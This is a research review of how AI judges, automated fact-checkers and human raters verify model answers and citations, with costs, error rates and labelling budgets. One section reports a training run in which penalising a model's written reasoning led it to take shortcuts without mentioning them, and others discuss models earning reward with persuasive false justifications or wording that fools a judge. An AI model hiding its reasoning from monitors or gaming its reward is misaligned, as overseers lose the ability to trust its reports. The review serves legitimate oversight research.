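The tool-using steps took most of the computing power in these experiments, and the team reused the results of those steps across comparisons to save money. On long factual answers, the tools improved the simple judge by 18 points and the better prompt improved it by 15, so a developer should probably try the prompt first. Giving GPT-4o access to search and code without the surrounding steps brought no notable improvement.

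### Fact-checking long answers

The fact-checking tool was a version of SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant ones, and checks the rest with Google Search. Its ratings matched those of crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers reviewed 100 disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

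Those figures don't show how many unsupported claims SAFE approves. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for SAFE and several newer systems. The approval rates below come from a set of human-labelled answers, and the search counts are averages over two test sets.

| Checker | Unsupported claims approved | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 65.6% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 19 |
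| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 16 |
| EAVer, using the small model Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42.1% | 0 |

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so it leaves out content such as opinions. VeriFastScore searches for evidence on each sentence, then uses one trained model to extract and check the claims together. It scored 46 out of 100 for accuracy in extracting the labelled claims, compared with 74 for EAVer. This matters because a checker can't test claims it doesn't extract.

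EAVer saves searches by grouping claims about the same person, event or other subject. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the whole group, briefly summarizes what it finds, and uses the summary to judge each claim. This makes checking much cheaper but, as with Jain and colleagues' routing, a confident mistake gets no further check.

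Before training, Qwen3-8B approved about 90% of unsupported claims. To teach it to check claims, Zheng and colleagues used 1,447 demonstrations of the whole process, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels. They then trained some versions further on 794 pairs of verdicts. Each pair contained a wrong verdict and a corrected one based on the same evidence. About half of the corrections changed "supported" to "unsupported", and the rest did the opposite, so the model couldn't improve just by rejecting more claims.

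OpenAI has used a related method to measure factual errors. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the model o3 listed the claims in an answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a web browser and marked each true, false or unsure. For answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access, which agreed with people on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had, but it didn't say how many. SAFE's review also favoured the AI, and in both cases the checker's developers did the review.

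### AI judges and human assessors on citations

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with trained human assessors on the narrower question of whether a cited passage supports a sentence. At TREC, a research conference where teams test search systems on shared tasks, 45 systems answered questions and cited passages from the web. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied and trained the assessors, who marked each sentence as having full, partial or no support. To keep the work affordable, they judged only the first passage cited for each sentence.

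On 22 topics, assessors worked from scratch. On another 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.

| | Assessor worked from scratch | Assessor saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o chose "partial", assessor chose "none" | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o chose "full", assessor chose "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

When assessors could see GPT-4o's label, disagreements over partial support were far less common, but complete contradictions were about as common as when they couldn't. The labels may have helped assessors notice support they would have missed, or assessors may have deferred to GPT-4o in borderline cases. Differences between the two groups of topics may also explain some of the change.

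In one borderline case, an answer claimed that Taylor Swift had become "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices. The cited article quoted someone who described her as "way less naive" after a breakup. GPT-4o marked this as partial support, and the assessor marked it as no support.

Another person then re-judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Where the original assessors had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessors 31%. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, or approved a claim from memory when the passage didn't back it. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or labeled a claim partially supported when it only shared the passage's theme.

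The re-check suggests that GPT-4o was at least as reliable as the assessors on disputed cases, but the re-check relied on one person's judgement. It also doesn't cover cases where GPT-4o and the assessor made the same mistake. A second AI judge might not catch GPT-4o's errors either. On the disputed cases from the first group of topics, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.60) much more than with the assessors (−0.20).

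### Judges that reject too much

AI judges in a newer benchmark were good at catching doctored claims but often rejected sound ones. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) started with a long report on 25 subjects, from beekeeping to black holes. They introduced errors into about 60% of its claims, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and links to irrelevant pages. Eight AI judges then decided, for 624 pairs of claims and citations, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. In one pair, the cited textbook was relevant but didn't support the claim, because it defined a Taylor series as an infinite sum and the claim described it as a finite one.

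The judges rejected from about 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of planted error. They also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims, depending on the judge. The two judges at the ends of that range had similar F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.65, but would give very different rewards. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

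| Judge | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims approved | Share of approvals that go to unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | about 14% | about 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | about 2% | about 16% |

Only 18.4% of the citations in this test supported their claims, so even a 14% false approval rate leads to many bad rewards. By Rad and colleagues' measure, the more lenient GPT-5.4-mini would still train a model faster, because the gap between its two approval rates is 68 points, compared with 51 for GPT-OSS-120B. That assumes the errors are random. If the 14% of unsupported citations that were approved share some feature that a model can learn to produce, the stricter judge is safer, though Leung and colleagues warn that a judge that rejects many sound citations may teach a model to hedge or cite less.

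More expensive judges were not reliably better. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B, but their F1 scores for factual support differed by no more than the margin of error. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was the best at judging relevance.

The labels came partly from six AI judges, which labelled every pair before a person reviewed all their decisions and settled the 378 on which they disagreed. Two of the six were also among the eight judges in the test. A reviewer could easily accept a mistake that all six made, and *AtomCite* (2026) reports that errors in automatic labels can be large enough to reverse the ranking of citation checkers. The test also used a single document, so the exact rates may not hold for others.

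A developer can adjust a judge's strictness if the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a method that uses human labels to find the score below which a citation should be flagged for review, given a target such as catching at least 90% of unsupported citations. The study used a small, locally run model as the judge because it separated supported from unsupported claims about as well as the alternatives. A less accurate judge can still meet the 90% target, but it will flag more sound citations. The guarantee depends on new citations resembling the labelled ones, and training a model against the judge could change the citations enough to break the guarantee.

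### What a correct answer does for an AI judge

Judging whether an answer is right often requires the same knowledge as answering the question. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this limits AI judges. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and each question and answer took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, and human experts graded 1,200 AI responses to all 200 questions.

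GPT-4o then saw pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the right one. The table gives its agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

| What GPT-4o received | Questions it could answer itself | Questions it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer as the reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer from an expert, GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it had itself got wrong. It did even worse when given its own wrong answer as the reference. This may help explain why Findeis and colleagues' judges did so badly on the word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve.

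The experts also had the reference answers when they graded, so the judge and the experts may have agreed partly because they followed the same text. A checked AI answer can also serve as the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, five AI judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given the experts' references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's checked answers, and 0.46 when given no reference. Checking an AI's answer is usually quicker than writing one, so this could save much of the hour per question.

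Skipping that check is risky. Krumdick and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the existing test. When they gave judges references with deliberate mistakes, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the score without a reference. Judges mostly rejected correct answers that didn't match the faulty reference, though they sometimes overruled the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also found that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they have learned. A developer therefore can't assume either that a judge will follow a faulty reference or that it will catch the error.

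References also help less when a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the reference answer raised its balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%, partly because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference. When the judge instead had to find errors in summaries, a reference summary led it to flag more correct sentences as wrong, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A summary can be accurate without including everything in the reference.

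### Proofs that a program can check

A machine-checked proof is the strictest form of verification. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Confident wording can't affect the result. The program checks the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so it would reject the miracle steps that an answer key lets through.

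OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows how much such checking can cover. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves roughly 400 without it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, meaning a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A reader can easily miss such an error in a long argument, but a proof checker stops at the step that no longer follows.

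Checking the remaining manuscripts by hand would take a long time. Pandit and colleagues' experts took about two and a half hours to check each olympiad solution. At that pace, 400 manuscripts would take around 1,000 hours, and research papers usually take longer.

The program can't check whether the formal theorem means the same as the claim in the paper. If the author accidentally adds an assumption or defines a term too narrowly, the code may prove something weaker than the paper claims. In training, a model could earn reward by proving an easier statement, so someone has to fix or check the statement beforehand, which takes much less reading than checking the whole proof. But most justifications, such as the reasons behind medical advice, can't be written as formal proofs.

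### Rewarding what the reasoning looks like

Some developers also have AI judges read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to look for signs of cheating. This can reveal problems that aren't visible in the final answer. The check becomes less reliable if the model's reward depends on what the judge finds.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which this happened by accident. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

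Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A judge can still read the reasoning and alert a person, as long as its findings don't affect the reward. The penalty can then depend on evidence outside the reasoning, such as the code the model submitted or a record of the files it changed.

Rewarding sound steps in a written solution, as Mang and colleagues did, is less risky in this respect, because the solution is part of the product and a false step in it is a mistake however the model reached its answer. But the judge still has to catch that step, and a model in training gets many chances to find wording that fools the judge, as Kenton and colleagues' solver did.

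## How much slower and dearer is verified rating?

According to published figures, a checked rating takes from about two minutes for a sentence to an hour for a piece of software, and raters earn $15 to $250 an hour. A developer choosing a protocol also needs to know how much rater time it takes to prevent one false reward, meaning a reward for a wrong justification.

### Reported times and prices

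*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had the slowest checks in the table below. It tested AI agents on repairing faults in real software, and people reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on the results by comparing the fault report, the official repair, the agent's repair and the logs from running it. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test for AI judges of answers about images, had the highest pay. It recruited experts in mathematics, 30 college-level subjects and general topics through Surge AI, a company that supplies raters.

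| Study and task | Raters | What they checked | Minutes per rating | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: one sentence | Crowdworkers, unassisted | Factual accuracy, using the web | 2.4 | By the hour |
| Jain and colleagues: one harder sentence | Crowdworkers with search results and quotations | Factual accuracy | 4.1 | By the hour |
| Nakano and colleagues: two answers to one question | Freelancers, mostly graduates | Support, relevance and coherence | About 10 | By the hour |
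| Malaviya and colleagues: one answer | Specialists in the field | Support, truth and sources, then corrections | 13.8 | $15 an hour, plus bonuses for extra time |
| Guan and colleagues: one software submission | Three full-time professionals | Whether the AI judge's verdict was right | About 60 | Amount not given |
| Yasunaga and colleagues: one answer to a knowledge or mathematics question | Three experts per answer | The whole solution, including its reasoning | Not given | $250 an hour |

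The rows aren't directly comparable, because a "rating" can cover one sentence or a whole repair. Per sentence, Malaviya and colleagues' specialists took about as long as Jain and colleagues' unassisted crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers had to find their own evidence, while the specialists were mostly given it and also had to rewrite faulty sentences. The table has no times for the same items rated without any check, so it can't show how much time checking adds.

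The price also rises with the number of raters per item. Three experts at $250 an hour each cost $12.50 a minute, so if each spends ten minutes on an answer, rating it costs $125.

Developers may also pay for ratings they don't use. In Jain and colleagues' first round, 475 people made about 42 ratings each, or roughly 20,000 in total. To stop fast workers from dominating, the team kept only each person's first 28, which left about 10,500. The paid time per usable rating was therefore closer to 4.5 minutes than 2.4. Each person's first paid hour also included a tutorial.

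If each review took an hour, Guan and colleagues' 946 reviews would take three people about eight working weeks. The AI judge typically took 3 to 5 minutes on the single-stage tasks and 6 to 16 minutes on the longest ones. Reviewers sided with the judge in 366 of 371 cases where it disagreed with an automatic test script. They read its reasoning before deciding, which may have saved time but may also have swayed them.

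### The price of one prevented false reward

Dividing the extra rater time by the number of false rewards prevented gives a more comparable measure. In the invented example of 100 justifications, 30 were wrong, and checking cut the number of wrong ones approved from 18 to 9. If checking raises the time per rating from 3 minutes to 10, which is closer to WebGPT's pace than the 9 minutes assumed earlier, raters work another 700 minutes to prevent nine false rewards, or about 78 minutes each. Preventing each one therefore costs about $19 at $15 an hour and $324 at $250 an hour.

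The same calculation works for a batch of any size:

minutes per false reward prevented = t / (w × f),

where t is the extra minutes per rating, w is the share of justifications that are wrong, and f is the fall in the false approval rate. In the example, that is 7 / (0.3 × 0.3). If 60% of the justifications were wrong, the figure would drop to 39 minutes, and if only 10% were wrong, it would rise to 233. Checking therefore gets dearer per false reward prevented as a model improves, even if raters work just as well as before.

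Jain and colleagues' routing experiment allows a rough estimate of the rater time needed to remove each error, counting all rating errors, including true sentences marked false. People rated the 280 sentences for which the AI checker's confidence was lowest. At about 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25.2 ratings an hour, unassisted raters needed about 61 hours. Their majority vote made about 31 fewer errors than the checker, so each error removed took about two hours. Raters who had search results and quotations worked more slowly but removed about 68 errors, at roughly an hour and a half each, so a slower protocol can take less time per error removed. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, as noted earlier.

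Having people rate all 1,918 sentences would have taken over 400 hours, not counting the discarded ratings. It would also have lowered accuracy, because the checker was more accurate than the raters on the full set.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight safety-related datasets.

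In one of their tasks, groups of three voted on whether a plan for a robot was safe. Unassisted groups got 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans wrong. The error rate was 18.8% for groups that saw an AI's suggested answers, and 15.1% for groups whose task the AI had split into smaller questions with suggested answers. Accuracy on safe plans rose with both kinds of help, so the assisted groups seem to have been more lenient. The researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. If the assistance did cause the extra errors, giving raters more time would not make it a way to prevent false rewards.

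The measure can also make a bad protocol look cheap. The raters in the earlier example who only became stricter would prevent nine false rewards without taking more time, but they would also withhold 28 deserved ones. A developer should therefore report the price along with the change in how many right justifications raters approve.

### Checking only a sample

A developer who can't afford to check everything can check a random sample and penalise the errors that raters find. For most of the WebGPT project, OpenAI required the full rating procedure in only a tenth of comparisons, although training didn't specially penalise the errors that the full procedure exposed.

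Suppose that an undetected false justification earns a reward of g and a detected one loses L. If raters check a share p of all justifications and find a share d of the errors among those they check, they catch a false justification with probability pd. Its expected reward is

(1 − pd)g − pdL.

This is negative when pd is greater than g/(g + L).

In the invented example, checking catches half the errors that raters would otherwise approve, so d is 0.5. If g is 1 and raters check 30% of justifications, checking adds 210 minutes per 100 justifications instead of 700, and raters catch a false justification 15% of the time.

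- If the penalty L is 1, the expected reward is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Even checking every justification would only bring it down to zero.
- If L is 9, the expected reward is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50. It turns negative as soon as raters check more than 20% of justifications.

Sampling doesn't reduce the rater time for each error caught. Checking 30% of the justifications prevents about 2.7 false rewards instead of 9, and each one still takes about 78 minutes of rater time. Any saving has to come from training, if the penalties teach the model not to give false justifications.

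The formula leaves out the reward for an honest answer. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so it favours an honest answer that reliably scores 1 over a false justification with an expected reward of 0.70. But if the honest answer is "I don't know" and raters score it at −1, training favours the false justification even when its expected reward is −0.50. A heavy penalty can also lower the reward for honest answers. If raters wrongly flag 10% of the correct justifications they check, then with L at 9 a correct justification's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.70.

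The formula also leaves out errors that checking never finds. A value of d = 0.5 could mean that raters have an even chance of catching any error, or that they catch every clumsy error and no polished ones. In the second case, a polished error always gets the full reward of 1, no matter how many justifications raters check or how large the penalty is, so heavier penalties would push the model towards polished errors.

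The selection also has to be unpredictable. If raters check only medical answers, for example, p is zero for everything else, and the model can learn the difference. When a developer trains on comparisons, a rater can only rank a false answer below another one, so a large penalty requires numerical scores or extra weight on the checked comparisons.

### Pay by the hour or by the item

A flat price per rating makes the rater bear the cost of checking. At 75 cents per rating, a rater earns $15 an hour if each rating takes 3 minutes, but only $4.50 if it takes 10. A careful rater would need $2.50 per rating to earn $15 an hour, but at that price one who skipped the check and took 3 minutes could earn $50 an hour. Hourly pay removes this reason to hurry and makes the developer pay for slow work, but it doesn't reward raters for finding errors.

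Some arrangements fall between hourly pay and pay per item. Malaviya and colleagues set an expected time for each task and paid bonuses to specialists who needed longer. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for a session they expected to last an hour, so slower raters earned less per hour, as they would if paid per item.

Jain and colleagues added an accuracy bonus to raters' hourly pay. It didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, and it seemed to slow raters by a similar amount whether or not they had AI help. Raters needed only six ratings to qualify, so working slowly hardly reduced their chances. Because everyone received an hourly rate, the experiment can't show whether hourly pay is better than pay by the item.

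Clearer instructions may be a cheaper way to improve ratings than higher pay. In pilot studies, Yasunaga and colleagues noticed experts marking answers down for ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the team told them to focus on major errors and omissions and made other changes to the instructions, all three experts agreed on 75% of correctness judgements, up from 61%. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the ratings were more accurate, but the improvement didn't require more raters per answer.

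### Fatigue

Some of these teams took precautions that should limit fatigue. Guan and colleagues capped the working day at eight hours. Malaviya and colleagues gave specialists only one to three answers per task because the work was intensive. But we can't tell from either precaution how quickly accuracy falls as people tire.

WebGPT's contractors could work for much longer in total. There were 56 of them, and the five most active supplied about half of the data, which included example answers as well as comparisons. At the average pace, those five would have worked roughly 500 hours each. In surveys of contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, most said they enjoyed the work, but a significant minority found it repetitive. Nakano and colleagues also asked what shortcuts they had found. Because five people supplied so much of the data, a shortcut one of them used could become a systematic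 error.

Fatigue is hard to separate from practice, which made Jain and colleagues' raters more accurate over time. Shi and colleagues did not estimate the effect of task order separately. Researchers could measure that effect by mixing gold-labeled items into every part of a session, in random order, and comparing early accuracy with late accuracy. If one item in ten were a test, the tests would take a tenth of the paid time.

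### Raters who quietly use chatbots

A tired rater, or one paid by the item, can also paste the question into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Wen and colleagues paid for correct verdicts but still caught some of their programming recruits using a chatbot, and removed them. It is unclear how common this is in commercial rating. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help in the instructions for the robot-plan task, but the other instructions they inspected had no rule on whether raters could search the web. Shi and colleagues don't know which raters used the internet, so some of the judgements they counted as human may have come from an AI.

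Their results suggest that a developer whose raters copied from a chatbot would be paying human wages for something closer to a second AI judge. Groups of three human raters made fairly different mistakes from an AI model, with an error correlation of 0.41, while the errors of two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. If someone could always pick the right answer when at least one member of a pair had it, pairing the human groups with either model would give 78–79% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the two models together.

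The danger is greatest when the rater consults the same model that wrote the justification, or a similar one. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups that saw Sonnet's suggested answers were right only 20.6% of the time. These raters used AI openly and saw up to three possible answers in random order, while a rater who secretly asks a chatbot for a verdict may see only one.

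Hourly pay wouldn't necessarily stop raters from copying a chatbot's verdict, since they could do that in the first minute of a ten-minute task and spend the other nine on something else. A ban on chatbots is also hard to enforce when people work on their own computers. Test items with known answers would help only if popular chatbots got some of them wrong, because a rater who copied from a chatbot could pass the rest.

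## Are a few verified labels worth more than many cheap ones?

A careful rating takes several times as long as a quick one, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy a few verified labels or many unverified ones. (A label is one recorded judgement, such as a rater's choice between two answers.) Which option trains the better reward model depends mainly on the kind of mistakes the quick raters make. Extra labels make up for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that most raters share.

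### Random mistakes

Suppose raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and a careful rater would prefer the right one with probability p. Quick raters have the same preferences, but each of their labels flips at random with probability e, perhaps because they misread something or clicked the wrong button. A quick label then favours the right answer with probability

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

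The first term covers raters who preferred the right answer and recorded it correctly, and the second covers raters who preferred the wrong answer but whose label flipped. Subtracting a half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Random flips therefore multiply the right answer's lead by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.25, the lead halves, so a preference of 56% to 44% becomes 53% to 47%. The margin of error on a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. In general, a quick label carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one.

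| Labels that flip at random | Information in each, compared with a clean label | Quick labels needed to match one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 4% | 25 |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

This calculation assumes that flips are independent and equally likely in both directions, and that preferences are weak, with p close to a half. Quick labels are worth less when preferences are strong. If careful raters would choose the right answer 90% of the time and e = 0.25, estimating that 90% takes about nine quick labels for each clean one. But as long as e is below a half, random flips only bring the two answers' scores closer together and don't reverse their order.

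Quick labels lose value steeply as their error rate approaches 50%. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, raters gave wrong verdicts 31.3% of the time before the model was trained with RLHF and 45.7% of the time after. If those errors had been random flips, one clean label would have been worth about 7 quick ones before training and about 135 after. The comparison is rough, because those raters judged single programs and leaned towards approval, but it suggests that a labelling budget large enough for an early model could be far too small for a more persuasive one.

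### Mistakes that most raters share

Now suppose that the wrong answer has the more convincing justification and that raters prefer it 60% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote would pick the right answer in this case and in one where raters prefer the right answer 60% of the time.

| Independent labels on the pair | Each label is right 60% of the time | Each label is right 40% of the time |
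|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A reward model trained on such labels would learn to score the wrong answer about 0.4 points above the right one. With 100 labels, the developer could conclude only that probably between 50% and 70% of raters prefer the wrong answer. With 10,000 labels, the range would narrow to between 59% and 61%. The extra labels would measure the raters' preference for the wrong answer more precisely without correcting it.

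The example assumes that raters judge independently and that the reward model learns nothing useful here from other comparisons. In practice, if raters are right about most other pairs, the reward model could learn enough about correctness from those pairs to avoid reproducing some of the raters' mistakes. It could also learn that raters prefer polished answers, and then favor polish in other comparisons.

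Adding a few verified labels may not fix the problem. Suppose the training data has 1,000 quick labels on pairs of this kind, 40% of them right, and the developer adds verified labels that are right 95% of the time. If training treats all labels alike, the developer needs more than 220 verified labels before most of the labels are right. A smaller verified set can still help if the developer gives it more weight, trains on it last, or uses it to find and remove bad labels.

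### Labelling many items once

A developer who buys unverified labels must also decide whether to collect several for each item. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, studied this choice for a fixed number of labels and an unlimited supply of items. Their method works even when each item has only one label:

1. Train a model on the labels as they are.
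2. Compare each worker's labels with the model's predictions to estimate how often that worker is wrong.
3. Train the model again, giving more weight to labels from reliable workers.

They proved that, for yes-or-no tasks with enough data, labelling each item once is the best use of the money if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The number of labels their proof requires grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as above.

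A rough calculation shows why labeling each item once works well. If workers are wrong 17.5% of the time, the majority of three workers is wrong about 8% of the time. By the formula above, that majority vote is worth about 0.7 clean labels, while the same three labels spread over three items are worth nearly 1.3.

In Khetan and colleagues' experiments, collecting one label per example worked best even when workers were much less accurate. In one experiment, only about a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed. Single labels also worked best in a test with 35,000 real labels from crowdworkers who marked the objects in photographs.

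The proof assumes, however, that a worker's error rate doesn't depend on the item. A persuasive justification breaks this assumption because it makes every rater more likely to be wrong about that item. If such items are common, the second step can backfire, because the model learns the majority's mistake and a rater who checked the source and disagreed looks unreliable.

Estimating reliability works well when raters differ widely in quality. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a method that learns how reliable each rater is. In a test on recognising personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, the researchers chose the raters who agreed most and least with the gold labels. With one label per comment, the method raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%.

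Majority voting sometimes gave worse results than keeping every rater's label. In a similar task about toxic comments, a model trained on majority votes scored 66.6%, while one trained on all the separate labels scored 70.8%, because unreliable raters could outvote reliable ones. On a dataset labeled by trained raters who were about equally reliable, estimating each rater's reliability made almost no difference.

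Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated raters with systematic errors, but they gave each rater a separate pattern of mistakes, so their results don't cover a bias that all raters share. No method can detect a shared bias just by comparing raters with one another. Recording who gave each label is still worthwhile, since it costs almost nothing and the method needs no other information about the raters.

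### Splitting a budget between cheap and correct labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how best to divide a budget between cheap and expensive labels for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question was right. The cheap labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the expensive ones were the correct answers from the datasets. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

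They set the price of a correct label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10. These are units of an invented currency, since correct labels for the problems they have in mind would cost far more than a real dollar. Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

- **Up to $64:** buy only cheap labels. The developer can't afford enough correct ones to teach the model much.
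- **From $256 to $512:** buy both. Cheap labels bring the model close to the best it can do with them, and correct labels then improve it further.
- **From about $1,024:** buy only correct labels.

The next table gives the best result at each budget for three of the tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels bought |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
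| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The shares are percentages of the number of labels, not of the money spent. At $257, the 90% share splits the budget roughly in half between the two kinds. At $1,025, the 30% share costs only about $40, so this row nearly matches the threshold for buying only correct labels.

These results don't fit a simple model of random errors. If correct labels cost ten times as much as cheap ones, then under the (1 − 2e)² rule, cheap labels are the better buy at any budget as long as fewer than 34% of them are wrong. But in the experiment, buying more cheap labels eventually stopped being worth the price. One likely reason is that a small model tends to fail on the same kinds of question, so additional labels repeat the same mistakes. Mallen and Belrose didn't test this explanation.

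Some changes to the method may get more accuracy from the same budget. Putting two example questions with cheap labels in the prompt raised accuracy on a $65 budget from 70% to 75%. Using the correct labels for the items on which the model had the lowest confidence after the first stage raised accuracy on a $257 budget from 77% to 79%, a gain within the margin of error. This second method also delays labelling until the first stage of training is over.

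Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a set of exam questions, training on 256 or even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's existing ability, but it brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached about 92% with roughly the smallest number of examples that OpenAI's training service accepts. That service differs in several ways from the researchers' set-up, so model size may not fully explain the result. If the pattern holds for reward models, a small verified set should work better with a large model that already has ability in the subject.

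The dollar thresholds shouldn't guide decisions about buying ratings. The experiment's cheap labels came from a small model, not from people reading explanations, and the wrong answers weren't written to persuade the labeller. Ratings of a model trained to win approval could be wrong much more often on the items that matter. Correct labels might then be the better purchase at a much lower budget.

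### A verified set that guides automatic labelling

Developers can also use verified labels to improve the cheap ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI did this on a large scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources, each already marked with a preferred answer, and kept 26 million after checking. Over 99% of the pairs included text written by AI models.

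Before a person judged a pair of answers, an AI model described the task, what a good answer would need and how to decide between the two answers. Raters had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Judging a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

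Some of that speed came from letting AI models check objective questions in advance. Raters still read the answers, but they already had the AI's verdict, and in other experiments having the verdict has led people to accept the AI's mistakes. Ten seconds also isn't long enough to open a source. The team gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and threw out those that raters couldn't decide, so the work was cheaper than checking the hardest justifications would be. The cost estimate may also be low because several of the researchers worked as raters without pay.

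The team then used the verified pairs to direct the AI labelling, repeating these steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs that AI judges have labelled so far, and test it on the verified pairs.
2. For each verified pair, search the unchecked pool for similar ones. If the reward model got the verified pair wrong, take eight. If it was right, take fewer the more confident it was.
3. Give the AI judges each new pair along with up to eight similar verified pairs as worked examples.
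4. Have several AI judges vote repeatedly, combine the votes, and add the result to the training data.

The first two steps focus the labelling on the reward model's weak spots, and the third shows the AI judges how people decided similar cases. These rounds covered about a million pairs.

People did not help label the remaining millions of pairs. The team trained a second reward model only on verified pairs and used it as a filter. A pair could pass without new labelling if its original label matched the choice of this model and that of either the first reward model or the AI judges. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed. When the company's two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%.

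Liu and colleagues say people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, though the weekly pace they report implies closer to 100,000. Either figure is less than 2% of the number of pairs in the final training set.

### What the verified labels added

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the team's initial reward model. Adding checked pairs improved it steadily. The scores below are averages over standard reward model tests, before and after the eight rounds.

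| How the team chose labels | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI judges and reward model, without verified examples | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Verified labels and AI judges guided by them | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

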